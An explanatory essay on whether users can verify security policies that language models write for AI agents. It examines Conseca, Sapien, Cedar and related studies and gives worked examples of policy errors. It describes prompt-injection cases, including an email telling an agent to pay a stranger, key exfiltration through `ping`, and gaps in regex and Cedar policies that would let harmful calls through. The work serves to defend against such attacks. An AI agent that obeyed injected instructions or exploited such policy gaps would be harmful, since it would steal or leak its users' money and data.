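# Can people check the security policies that machines write for AI agents?

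## What is a machine-generated security policy, and what does it mean to check one?

A security policy for an AI agent is a set of explicit rules that decide which actions the agent may take. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as those for reading a mailbox, running a command on a computer or sending a payment. Each action it proposes is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, as in `send_payment("Ben", 40)`. People used to write the rules for software by hand. Several research groups now have language models write them, often with a new policy for every task. The person the agent works for may therefore depend on rules that no person wrote and perhaps no one has read. It is far from obvious that this person could tell what the rules allow by reading them.

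Suppose Ana runs a small online shop and gives an agent access to her mailbox and her payment account. On Monday she asks it to refund Ben, a customer whose $40 parcel never arrived. On Tuesday she asks it to summarize her unread mail. One unread message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any software assistant that processes the mailbox to pay $400 to a given account. The model receives Ana's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text and has no reliable way to distinguish what Ana has authorized, so the agent may well propose the payment. The stranger's instruction is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it act for someone else. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives another example, in which an email gets an agent to forward a copy of all incoming mail to an attacker.

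Computer security has long dealt with programs that may misbehave by imposing outside limits on what they can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies this approach to agents and treats the model as an untrusted component. Two of its principles matter most here: least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, and complete mediation, which means checking every request with no way to bypass the check. The enforcer, called a "reference monitor" in older literature, compares each proposed tool call with the policy and allows or blocks it. If Tuesday's policy only lets the agent read mail, the agent can't move the $400, even if the stranger's message has completely misled the model.

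### Why one fixed policy is not enough

Monday's refund makes this hard. A policy that forbids payments keeps Ana safe on Tuesday but makes the agent useless on Monday, while one that permits them allows the refund but leaves her exposed on Tuesday. Finer conditions only partly help. A $50 ceiling still lets a stranger take $49, and a list of known customers still lets Ben plant a request for a second refund in an email and collect it during the summary. Paying Ben $40 is right on Monday and theft on Tuesday, but the tool call is identical on both days.

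Older systems mostly avoided the problem because their programs had narrow purposes. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick permissions from a list and show them to the user at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no developer who can do this in advance, because the user types a request, and the request can change while the agent works.

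Hand-written rules are still useful for blocking actions that are bad under nearly any task. *Policy engine*, part of the manual for Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, starts with a rule that blocks every command beginning with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. Even this rule is a problem for a programmer who wants the agent to delete an old build folder. Fixed rules can also allow harmful actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let `ping` run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a prompt hidden in a code file made the agent use such a command to send out secret keys inside a network address lookup.

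### Conseca, a generator of policies for single tasks

Ideally, a personal security expert would write a policy for each request, but nobody can afford that, so *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes using a language model instead. Its framework, Conseca, produces contextual policies. A policy generator writes each one for a single task, using the user's request and other trusted information.

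After the user types a request and before the agent acts, the generator receives the request, the documentation of the available tools, and any background information the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this trusted context included the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and mail categories, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the text of incoming emails, so a stranger cannot loosen the policy by what they write in an email.

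Keeping untrusted text out of the generator's context can make its rules looser. With an address list, for example, the generator can restrict the agent to one team's address instead of having to allow everyone at the company. But each addition to the trusted context is also something an attacker might control, and even an email address is long enough to hold a malicious instruction. The worst case is a request to do whatever the manager's latest email asks for. The generator then has to write rules without knowing which actions the task requires, because they are listed in an email it isn't allowed to read.

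The generated policy has an entry for each tool function. Each entry contains a decision on whether the agent may use the function in this task, a condition on the arguments, and a plain-language rationale for the rule. In the prototype, the conditions are regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. For a file-tidying task, the delete command might have the condition `/tmp/.*`, which matches anything in the temporary folder, with the rationale that the agent should remove only temporary files. For answering urgent work mail, the generator put conditions on the sender, the recipient and the subject line. The developers steer the generator by including a few example policies in its prompt.

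From then on, the generator is not involved. Ordinary Python code checks each proposed call against the policy, first confirming that the function is allowed at all and then that each argument matches its pattern. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer, and no wording in an email can change the result of a pattern match. When the enforcer blocks a call, the agent receives the rationale and can try something else, up to a limit of ten failures.

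If the generator, the enforcement code and the trusted context are all trustworthy, no tool call runs outside the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the rules depend on how well the generator has understood the user's preferences, the social norms around the task and the steps the task requires.

#### How much of this do people verify?

Tsai and Bagdasarian call the policies "human-verifiable" in their abstract but claim less in the body of the paper. Developers can ask users to approve a policy before the task begins, but they don't have to. A user, a developer or a trusted third party can read logged policies afterwards. The design relies on experts, "perhaps automated", to check whether a rationale matches its rule. Toward the end of the paper, Tsai and Bagdasarian describe the generated policies as more fine-grained but "less auditable",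 and the slides for their May 2025 talk list "Can we trust generated policies?" among the open questions. "Human-verifiable" seems best read as meaning that the policy contains text a person could read. The paper has no evidence for the much stronger claim that an ordinary user would catch a bad rule.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's paper has evidence only about the agent. They invented 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report of how many were removed, and ran each one five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Linux machine with made-up users and mailboxes. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a specific address.

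| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 (average of five trials) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permits everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

We can learn little from the zero, since all 20 tasks involved writing something. Comparing Conseca with the permissive fixed policy is more informative, because the agent got about as much work done under each, but the permissive policy did not stop the forwarding. Without a policy, the agent forwarded mail even when the user had only asked it to sort messages into categories. With Conseca, forwarding was possible in just one task, where the user had told the agent to carry out any requests in urgent emails.

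Conseca did worse than the unrestricted agent because it blocked steps that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file to hold a summary, and the rather basic agent then got stuck. Oddly, the permissive policy apparently blocked such steps too, though it was meant to forbid only deletion. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary, which seems right because the tasks were synthetic, the attack was a single email, and Google has since replaced the model several times. The results are some evidence on whether whole generated policies can work, but they don't show whether anyone can check them, since no human reader took part.

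#### Other generators, other checkers

Conseca is one design among many. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) sorts defenses for agents by where their policies come from, and it often lists a language model as the source, alongside user configuration and interactive approval. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) translates agent prompts, tool descriptions and written policy documents into Cedar, a formal policy language, using a loop in which a generator drafts and a critic objects. In *ActGov* (2026), the language model may only propose rules, and a rule set goes live only if a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, finds none. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) produces a readable draft for security engineers to review. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the researchers generated policies for ten tasks,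 corrected them by hand and used a few as examples for the rest. In these designs, a critic, a solver, security engineers or the researchers themselves check the policies, and Ana, whose money it is, has no obvious part in the checking.

### A definition of checking

For a given task, let A be the set of possible tool calls, each with its particular arguments, that the user would accept, and let P be the set that the policy permits. Calls in P but outside A are over-permission, meaning the policy allows something the task does not justify. Calls in A but outside P are over-restriction, meaning the policy blocks something the task needs. The policy fits the task when P and A are the same set, and checking the policy means finding out whether and where they differ. *Environment Steering* calls these errors "false negatives" and "false positives", respectively, and acknowledges that its generated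 policies may contain both.

A single short rule can permit both too much and too little. Suppose that for Monday's refund the generator permits payments of up to $50 to anyone on the customer list. A $40 payment to Ben is in both P and A. A $50 payment to another customer is in P but not in A. If Ana would also want to refund Ben's $12 postage, a $52 payment to him is in A but not in P. She is likely to notice only the second mistake, because it makes the refund fail. Over-permission has no visible effect until someone exploits it, so a user who judges a policy by whether the agent gets the job done will tend to miss the more dangerous kind of error.

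This definition is hard to apply. P is usually too large to list, since a pattern that accepts any address at a company accepts endlessly many, so a reader has to work out from the rules which calls they allow. The size of the mismatch is also a poor guide to how much it matters, because one payment to a thief is worse than many needless file reads. And A is not written down anywhere. Ana can probably recognize a bad call, but she has not thought through all the good ones, and some of them depend on emails she has yet to open.

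Conseca's enforcer checks each call separately, so if it allows an email that is harmless when sent once, it will also allow a thousand copies. The definition still works if A and P contain sequences of calls instead of single calls, but the policy then becomes much harder for a reader to check.

### Three questions that "checking" runs together

**Does the policy match the intention?** Answering this means comparing P with A, and only the user can finally settle what belongs in A. Software can compare P with something already written. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the system derives both a policy, written as program code, and a list of conditions from one request, and must then guarantee that the code meets the conditions. If the system misreads the request, both can contain the same mistake, and the code will still meet the conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a stricter standard,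 under which the natural-language source and the formal policy must agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. It acknowledges that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. Even a policy that fully agreed with Ana's words could fail to match her intention, because a request to summarize her mail doesn't mention that she doesn't want to pay strangers.

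**Does the description match the policy?** Few people will read regular expressions if there is a sentence next to them. A description is faithful if it says neither more nor less than the policy allows. Let D be the calls that a reader of the description would believe the policy permits. A user who approves a policy based on its description has compared D with A, and learns about P only if D and P are the same. In one example from the slides of Tsai and Bagdasarian, the rule for a backup task lets the agent delete anything in the temporary folder. The rationale describes cleaning up temporary files that the backup created, and adds that safe file creation and error handling are crucial, though the rule requires neither of these. Someone who read only the rationale would not realize that the agent may also delete temporary files unrelated to the backup.

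**Is the policy enforced?** Understanding a rule is of little use if something else decides which calls run. Conseca enforces its policies by pattern matching, but products that adopt its design do not necessarily do the same. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, a short university notice, reports that Google's platform for business agents now uses the design. In the product as Google Cloud documents it, administrators write constraints in plain English, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75, and a language model judges each proposed call against those constraints and the user's request. This is automated review, in which a model makes a new decision for each action and no formal rule is involved. P is then whatever the model decides at the time, so a reader can understand every word of a constraint without knowing for certain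 which calls will be allowed. Gemini CLI likewise has an optional setting named after Conseca, off by default, in which a language model both generates the policy and enforces it.

### Policies, plans and single actions

What Ana checks depends on when she checks it. If she reads the policy before the agent starts, she judges all of P at once, including calls that the agent will never propose. If she approves a plan, she sees only the steps the agent intends to take, which are shorter and more concrete. But the agent may have drawn up the plan before it opened the mail, and her approval protects her only if an enforcer then holds the agent to those steps. A permission prompt, a dialog that asks her to allow or deny one action, comes last and shows her the actual amount and recipient. Deciding whether one call belongs in A is surely the easiest of these judgments to make once, but she may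 have to make it fifty times in an afternoon.

Evidence about one of these activities only partly applies to another. There is little direct evidence on ordinary users reading a whole generated policy for an agent. The closest studies cover single actions, rules that people wrote for themselves, and older permission systems such as those on phones. If phone users tap through a dialog without reading it, that is a reason to worry about permission prompts for agents, but it is weaker evidence about someone who reads a policy once, before giving an agent access to a payment account, to see what the agent may do with it.

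## What can be wrong in a generated policy, and how often is it?

Tsai and Bagdasarian print an example policy that Conseca generated, and it is short enough to check by hand. The user, Alice, asks the agent to get her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The generator has her username and a list of email addresses. The policy forbids `delete_email`, with the rationale that this task involves no deleting, and almost anyone could check that. It allows `send_email` if three of the arguments match three patterns.

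| Argument | Pattern | Rationale, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | `alice` | The sender must be the current user |
| Recipient | `.*@work\.com` | The recipient must be one of the users in the work email list |
| Subject | `.*urgent.*` | The subject must contain "urgent" |

In these patterns, `.*` stands for any run of characters, including none, and `\.` stands for an ordinary dot. Each row looks about right but can match text it shouldn't, because `re.search`, the Python function that applies the patterns, succeeds if the pattern occurs anywhere in the text. It finds `alice` in "malice", and it finds `@work.com` in `bob@work.com.example.net`, an address that the owner of example.net controls. It is also case-sensitive, so `urgent` does not match "URGENT".

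Tsai and Bagdasarian give the policy as an example and do not test it. The verdicts below follow from how `re.search` treats the three patterns. The last three columns correspond to A, D and P in the definition of checking.

| Sender and recipient | Subject | Alice accepts? | Rationale permits? | Patterns permit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` to `bob@work.com` | Re: urgent: server down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
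| `alice` to `bob@work.com` | Re: server down, call me now | Yes | No | No |
| `alice` to `bob@work.com` | Re: URGENT: server down | Yes | Yes | No |
| `alice` to `bob@work.com.example.net` | Re: urgent: server down | No | No | Yes |
| `malice` to `bob@work.com` | Re: urgent: server down | No | No | Yes |
| `alice` to `carol@work.com`, with Alice's medical results in the body | urgent | No | Yes | Yes |

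The fourth call is the most worrying because anyone who owns a domain can set up an address like this one, and the policy would let the agent send mail to it. The prototype only moved mail between users on one machine, so nothing could have leaked this way in the experiment. A real mail tool would deliver the message. The fifth call is probably harmless, since most mail systems won't let an agent send from an account it hasn't logged in to.

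Both mistakes would disappear if the policy used `re.fullmatch`, which requires the pattern to cover the whole text. The recipient pattern begins with a `.*` that does nothing under `re.search`, which suggests it was meant for whole-text matching. So the security of the recipient rule depends on which Python function the policy calls, and Alice has no reason to know about those functions. Even with `re.fullmatch`, the pattern would accept every address at the company, including any all-staff list, while the rationale limits recipients to listed users. The generator had the list and could have written out the addresses.

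The second and third calls err in the other direction. Alice would presumably notice before long that some of her replies never went out. In the second call the rule and the rationale agree, but both are wrong, because Alice asked about urgent messages and the generator took this to mean messages with a certain word in the subject line. A message titled "Not urgent: lunch on Friday" would pass. The policy may also have a worse problem of the same kind, since the paper's sample command for the email tool addresses a colleague as `bob`. If the agent writes recipients that way, the policy blocks every reply.

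The policy allows the sixth call because it has no condition on the body of the email. It also has no condition on attachments, though the prototype's email tool supports them. The policy doesn't require Carol to have written to Alice first, so it permits new emails as well as responses.

In the slides for their talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian show the same three patterns for a different request, to forward mail about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The patterns allow mail to go to anyone at the company, not just that engineer. The generator probably couldn't do much better, since the trusted context on the slide contains addresses and usernames but no duty roster. The slide also shows that forwarding goes through `send_email`. The planted email in their experiment asked for mail to be forwarded to `employee@work.com`, and these patterns would permit that whenever the subject contained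 "urgent". Since Conseca blocked nearly all of the forwarding, either the policies for those tasks were stricter than this one or the attempted subject lines lacked the word.

### How often models get business rules wrong

The best error counts come from business access control, where a model turns a written requirement, such as which nurses may read which records, into rules for a company's software. Researchers can score those rules because they have a reference answer to compare them with.

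*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gave models 375 such requirements to translate into Cedar. Each requirement came with checks that set the most a policy may allow and the least it must allow, and a solver decided whether the policy met them. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. On average, GPT-6 Astra passed 71% of the checks for a requirement and Claude Opus 5 passed 73%, so most of the faulty policies were partly right, and a reader has to find the part that is wrong.

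One of their requirements shows how this happens. It confines payments by finance managers to business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, though a manager on the corporate network can skip that condition. The exception lifts the need for approval and leaves the business hours in place, so the correct condition is:

business hours AND (approved invoice OR corporate network)

Cedar allows a request if any permitting rule applies and no forbidding rule does. A natural way to write the policy is with one rule permitting payments for approved invoices during business hours and another permitting payments from the corporate network. The second rule alone lets a manager at the office pay an unapproved invoice at three on a Sunday morning. Yet someone checking the policy against the requirement phrase by phrase would find nothing missing. Zhou and colleagues call such mistakes "hard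 to spot by reading the policy".

The one-third figure may not be typical. A program assembled the requirements by combining constraints, roles and exceptions, and GPT-5.5 then put them into English, so they are probably more intricate than most of what people ask for. The two frontier models had one attempt, with no worked examples or feedback. If the English was ambiguous, a policy based on a reasonable reading could still fail the checks. But the setup probably doesn't explain all the failures. Zhou and colleagues trained two small open models on thousands of verified examples from the same source, and the better one got only 48.0% of the policies fully right.

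Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, compared two ways of translating 372 access statements from the ACRE collection into a different language, Rego. The baseline was a single prompt to a Claude model. The structured method used the same model but first split each statement into parts such as subject, action and condition, checked those parts against a list of permitted terms, and then put the generated code through repair rounds and automatic tests. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, met style rules and passed the tests. The single prompt produced correct policies for 15.3% of the statements, and the structured method for 50.3%.

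Much of that gap is about whether there was a policy at all, because the single prompt returned none for 295 of the 372 statements. A missing policy is at least an obvious failure. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced one, the single prompt got 74.0% right and the structured method 90.9%. Within those 77, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy looked at three features that matter for security:

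| What the statement called for | Statements | Correct with single prompt | Correct with structured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active rule denying an action | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A condition that users own the record | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A condition on the record's status, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that the single prompt got the deny rule wrong in 62.5% of cases (five of eight policies), left out the ownership condition in 60% (three of five) and left out the status condition in 44% (four of nine). One policy more or fewer would change each percentage by 11 to 20 points, so I take them as evidence that these errors happen, not as estimates of how often.

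A typical deny failure was a policy that set the default answer to "not allowed" but included no rule that actively denied the action. On its own, such a policy still refuses the action, because nothing in it grants permission. It fails when another rule in the system allows the action, or when the enforcing program looks for an explicit denial and finds none. The structured method scored perfectly because it searched each statement for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and sent the code back if the matching condition was missing. This check is sensible, but it only catches omissions someone has anticipated. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to add time conditions such as "during business hours", which the search does not yet cover.

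In an earlier study, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write policies in the policy language of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They first gave the model 100 lists of specific requests to allow or deny, and the resulting policies decided 83.8% of the requests correctly on average. They then gave it 47 loose descriptions in ordinary English, each written by a software engineer from an existing policy. In most cases the generated policy and the original each allowed something the other did not, and manual inspection showed that the generated policies were too broad. The model did much better when the engineer wrote the same requirements in a strict, SQL-like form. This suggests that loose descriptions were a large part of the problem, and an agent's user will also type loose descriptions.

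People make these mistakes too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes model-written policies as often "mostly correct" with subtle deviations, but adds that hand-written policies are also hard to verify. The percentages above compare models and methods with one another, so we can't tell from them whether a human administrator would have done better on the same requirements.

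These error rates also don't carry over directly to policies that a model writes for a single agent task. A business requirement includes its conditions, but Ana's request to refund Ben omits nearly all of them, so the generator has to supply them. However, her policy covers only one person and a few tools, with no hierarchy of roles to get wrong. A company's policy may stay in force for years, which gives administrators time to find and correct its faults. Because Ana's policy applies for only a few minutes, any one error can do less damage, but the generator can make new errors with every task. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, so the error rate for her policies could be higher or lower.

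### What is known about rules for agents

Some newer work directly measures defects in rules for tool calls. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, turn the written customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules for individual tools. A program then compared each candidate rule with the tool definitions and found structural defects, meaning that the rule could not work as written, in 36.7% of the 79 candidates for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for the shop.

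In one case, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read information, such as the one that checks a flight's status. Other rules referred to arguments that the tool did not have. A much larger model still produced six rules of this kind among 91 candidates, so scale reduces these defects but does not eliminate them.

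People would notice most of these defects quickly because the agent would stop working. A rule can also be well formed but too weak. In a later test on travel tasks, one compiled rule was looser than the clause it came from and let through an attacker's instruction to write a calendar entry.

These rules came from company documents and stayed the same for every task. The closest evidence on per-task policies is a comparison in which Yu and colleagues reran Progent, a system in which a language model writes rules for each user request and ordinary code enforces them. They used gemma-4-26B as both agent and policy generator on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a test that plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Generated policies reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% without a defense to 5.6%, or 16 of 288 attempts. The share of tasks the agent completed when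 no one was attacking it also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%.

Of the 16 successful attacks, nine came from a request to pay a bill "like last month", three from a request to pay the bill in a named file, and four from refund requests like "send them the difference". None of these requests contains the recipient's account number, so the generator had nothing to restrict the recipient to, and the policy allowed the attacker's account. The policy was too broad, but this isn't quite a mistake by the model, which lacked the information to write a narrower one.

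Yu and colleagues' own system has a fixed rule allowing payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. The system refused every payment to the attacker, but in the bill-file task it also refused the genuine payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. If the policy must be written before the agent opens the bill, and nothing in the bill is trusted, the policy will be too loose or too strict for this task.

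Yu and colleagues compared Progent with their own competing system, and they ran Progent on a small model. They note that Progent's developers report only 1.0% of attacks succeeding, with about a three-point drop in completed tasks. A loose policy affects these figures only if an attacker targets the gap and the agent falls for the attack, so the share of policies that were over-permissive could be much higher than either 5.6% or 1.0%.

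Larger models don't seem to remove the need for review. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules for coding agents, robots and agents that operate a computer, and the researchers used the rules without correcting them. The rules were effective overall, but some fitted particular examples too closely and others were too abstract to connect with a concrete risk. *AIR* concludes that people need to validate and correct such rules.

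### Which errors can a reader see?

These studies counted errors with software, tests or the researchers' own inspection. They did not measure how many of those errors an ordinary user would notice, so the discussion below infers this from what a reader can see in a policy.

A wrong value is the easiest error to see. If Ana asks for a $40 refund and the policy permits $400, she can see the number in the policy and knows it should be $40. A rule that names a nonexistent tool or argument is harder for her to spot, but a simple program can catch it.

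A misread request is harder to catch. The rationale accurately describes the rule that replies must have "urgent" in the subject, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. Alice would have to think about how her colleagues title their emails. But she is well placed to do this, and the mistake is stated in words she understands.

When a rule is broader than it looks, a reader can't tell from its wording alone. The recipient pattern mentions the company's domain, so a reader will naturally assume that it keeps mail inside the company. To see the problem, she has to know how the enforcer interprets the pattern. In the Cedar payment policy, each rule is reasonable, and the fault comes from how Cedar combines them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe a simpler case, in which a requirement about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule that accepts anyone whose role is nurse. A reader might catch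 that error if she slowly compared the rule with the original requirement.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the policy doesn't show what is missing. If the generator leaves out a whole tool, Conseca blocks it and the user finds out. If the generator permits a tool but leaves out a condition, everything appears to work. Alice's policy has three conditions on `send_email`, each with a rationale, but none restricts the body. To notice this, she would have to remember that the function has a fourth argument, which the policy never mentions, and consider what an attacker might put in it. She would need her own list of what the policy should contain, since reading the policy more carefully wouldn't reveal the gap, and she would have little need for the generator if she already had that list.

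The same difficulty arises when the rules are good. In one *Environment Steering* example, a user asks for a summary of the patient Jane Smith's recent visit, and the model generates two rules for the final answer. One checks it against a blacklist, and the other forbids references to other patients. Both seem sensible. To determine whether two rules were enough, the researchers checked the policy against the requirements of the task and the benchmark. A user has only her request, not a list of requirements to check the policy against.

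Some missing rules concern combinations of actions. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested human-written rules for agents' tools in 20 scenarios. In some of these, each step was acceptable but the sequence was not, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. The full set of rules produced the correct decision in all 20 scenarios, but removing the rules about combinations and about whether a tool behaves as described reduced performance substantially. A reader could check every line of the reduced policy and find none that was wrong. To find the missing rules about combinations, she would have to work out which combinations needed one, and 20 tools form 380 ordered pairs of different tools, before counting longer sequences.

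## Which formats can a non-expert read, and what do they give up?

Part of the trouble with Alice's policy was that it used a pattern instead of a written-out list of addresses, which would have been easier to read and stricter. More often, formats that are easier to read can express fewer limits, and the generator has to leave out any limit the format can't express.

### One payment in five formats

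*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Pay my Acme invoice" as an example. Suppose Ana makes this request and her accounting software gives the agent two tools. `list_invoices` returns the vendor and amount of each open invoice, and `pay` takes a vendor and an amount in whole dollars. The Acme invoice is for $180. Ana doesn't mention the amount, and the generator runs before the agent has opened anything, so the generator doesn't have the amount. The policies below are made-up examples that follow each format's rules.

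The shortest is a list of allowed tools:

```
list_invoices, pay
```

Ana can predict the enforcer's decisions if she knows only what each tool does and that the enforcer blocks every tool not on the list. But the list permits a payment of any size to anyone.

Argument rules with patterns, as in Conseca, are narrower:

```
list_invoices   allowed
pay             vendor:  ^Acme$
                amount:  ^([0-9]|[1-9][0-9]|[1-4][0-9][0-9]|500)$
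```

The long pattern matches any whole number from 0 to 500, an upper limit the generator had to guess. To read it, Ana must know that `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text, `|` means "or", and `[1-4]` matches one digit from 1 to 4. Without `^` and `$`, the vendor rule would have the same gap as Alice's recipient pattern and accept "Acme Refunds Ltd".

In Cedar, the same limits look like this:

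```
permit(principal, action == Action::"list_invoices", resource);
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.input.vendor == "Acme" && context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

Most people could guess what the last line does. Ana would still need to know that Cedar denies anything no rule permits, and how it combines rules, which is where the business-hours payment policy went wrong. AWS, which developed the language, calls it "readable by humans", and it is, compared with the pattern above. Small errors are still easy to miss. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a page in the manual for its agent platform, describes a refund rule as requiring "$500 or less", but the code below it has `< 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500.

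Sapien is a policy language for sequences of tool calls. Tiffany and colleagues' policy for this request blocks three failures, namely paying before reading the invoices, paying a different vendor, and paying a made-up amount. A policy that follows their grammar and blocks all three could look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))

def on_invoice(amount):
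    return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

The first line lets the agent list the invoices, store the result under the name `inv`, and then make one payment. The rest is ordinary Python that looks for an Acme invoice with the proposed amount. Ana would need to know Sapien's symbols, enough Python to follow the function, and what the invoice records contain. She would also need to know that Sapien doesn't restrict arguments that the policy doesn't mention. If `pay` had an optional third argument for the destination account, this policy would let the agent send the $180 to any account.

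Finally, a plain sentence:

> The agent may look at my invoices and pay the Acme invoice once, for the amount on it.

Ana can read this sentence without training, but whether she can predict what will happen depends on what enforces it. If the sentence itself is the policy, as with the plain-language rules that UMass describes in Google Cloud's agent platform, a model decides whether a payment to "Acme Ltd" counts, and Ana would have to predict that decision. If the sentence only accompanies one of the formal policies, her prediction is reliable only where the sentence and the policy agree.

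The four formal versions make different decisions:

| Proposed call | Ana accepts? | Tool list | Patterns | Cedar | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme $180 after listing the invoices | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pay another vendor $180 | No | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Pay Acme $450 | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Pay Acme $180 a second time | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
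| List the invoices again before paying | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

The patterns and the Cedar rules give the same result in every row, although Cedar is much easier to read, so a less readable format isn't always stricter. Only the Sapien policy stops the wrong amount and the second payment, but it is also the only one that blocks something harmless, which is listing the invoices a second time. Its expression contains `list_invoices` without an asterisk, which means exactly once. Ana would have to notice the missing asterisk to spot the problem.

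Learning one notation can make another harder to read. In a regular expression, a dot stands for any character and an asterisk repeats whatever comes before it. In Sapien, the dot means "and then", and the asterisk repeats a whole tool call. In Cedar's `like` operator, an asterisk matches any text, as in an AWS example that accepts every role in an account. The condition `vendor like "Acme*"` would let the agent pay "Acme Refunds Ltd".

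### Rules that remember earlier actions

Sapien's designers include Tsai and Bagdasarian, who had earlier built Conseca. They argue for a more complicated language because the correct action often depends on something the agent learns during the task. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the recipient isn't known when the rule is written, but the rule can require the agent to read the transaction history first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it.

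A Sapien expression can put tool calls in order, allow a choice between them, repeat them, or let two subtasks proceed side by side while each keeps its own order. The enforcer permits a new call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could begin a sequence that the expression allows.

Following this by hand quickly becomes difficult. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, the agent must forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and reply to a question from Bob. Each subtask begins with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, so the enforcer tracks both possibilities. After a second search, for "Acme", there are still two ways to match searches to subtasks. The enforcer can check which search returned an Acme invoice, and discard the wrong match, only when the agent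 forwards a message. Someone checking whether the policy permits a particular forward would have to track the possible matches in the same way.

The Python checks are hard to review because the expression shows only a function's name, such as `on_invoice`, and nothing guarantees that the name matches what the function does. Even a correct function uses the data without checking whether it is genuine. If a stranger can get a fake $450 Acme invoice onto Ana's list, the policy above permits the agent to pay it. Tiffany and colleagues accept that enforcement may use data an attacker has touched, because the attacker can't change the rules applied to it. This is true, but a reader who wants to know what the policy allows must also find out who can write to the invoice list.

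Ordinary code can't check some properties, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, a Sapien policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question and show it only the relevant texts. It is hard to predict how the model will answer, even though the question is easy to read. A wrong answer does limited damage, because the model can only further restrict what the other rules allow. An attacker who tricks it into approving a bad summary still can't change the recipient if the policy fixes the address.

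The feature that matters most for someone checking a policy in advance is probably the deferred part. One example request is "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The agent has to fetch the page before anyone can say which actions are appropriate, so the initial policy is very short:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

After the agent fetches the page, Sapien gives the page's text to the policy generator, which writes the missing part of the policy. In the example, the page contains instructions to forward an invoice and send a summary to Alice. The new rules permit at most two calls that change anything, both with fixed recipients. This is much tighter than permitting every tool after the fetch. But if Bob reads the policy before the agent starts, he can only confirm that the agent may open his own to-do list. To approve the rest, he would have to come back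 halfway through the task, and generating each missing part took between 74 and 196 seconds on average, depending on the model. Anyone who can edit the page can also influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues reply that Bob has delegated his instructions to the page, just as if he had pasted its text into his request.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a new language that accepts every Cedar policy and adds conditions on earlier actions. AWS gives a sample rule that permits a transfer only if the agent has looked up the balance of the same account within the past hour. The operator for this condition, `formerly within 1h`, is close to English, so a reader will probably get the gist. But the gist isn't enough to judge whether the rule is safe. If the lookup works for any account, a hijacked agent can look up the attacker's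 account and then pay it.

AWS's *Temporal policies* lists other facts a reader would need. A rule applies only within the current session, and the caller decides when a new session begins, so a limit on the number of payments restarts from zero each time. A condition that counts how often an action has occurred includes the current request. Requests and responses are different kinds of events, and a spending cap that adds up the wrong kind can let several simultaneous transfers through. InfoQ notes that the safe and unsafe versions of such a cap differ by one word. These rules also lose the automated analysis available for plain Cedar, so they are harder for software to check too.

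### How much protection does a simple list lose?

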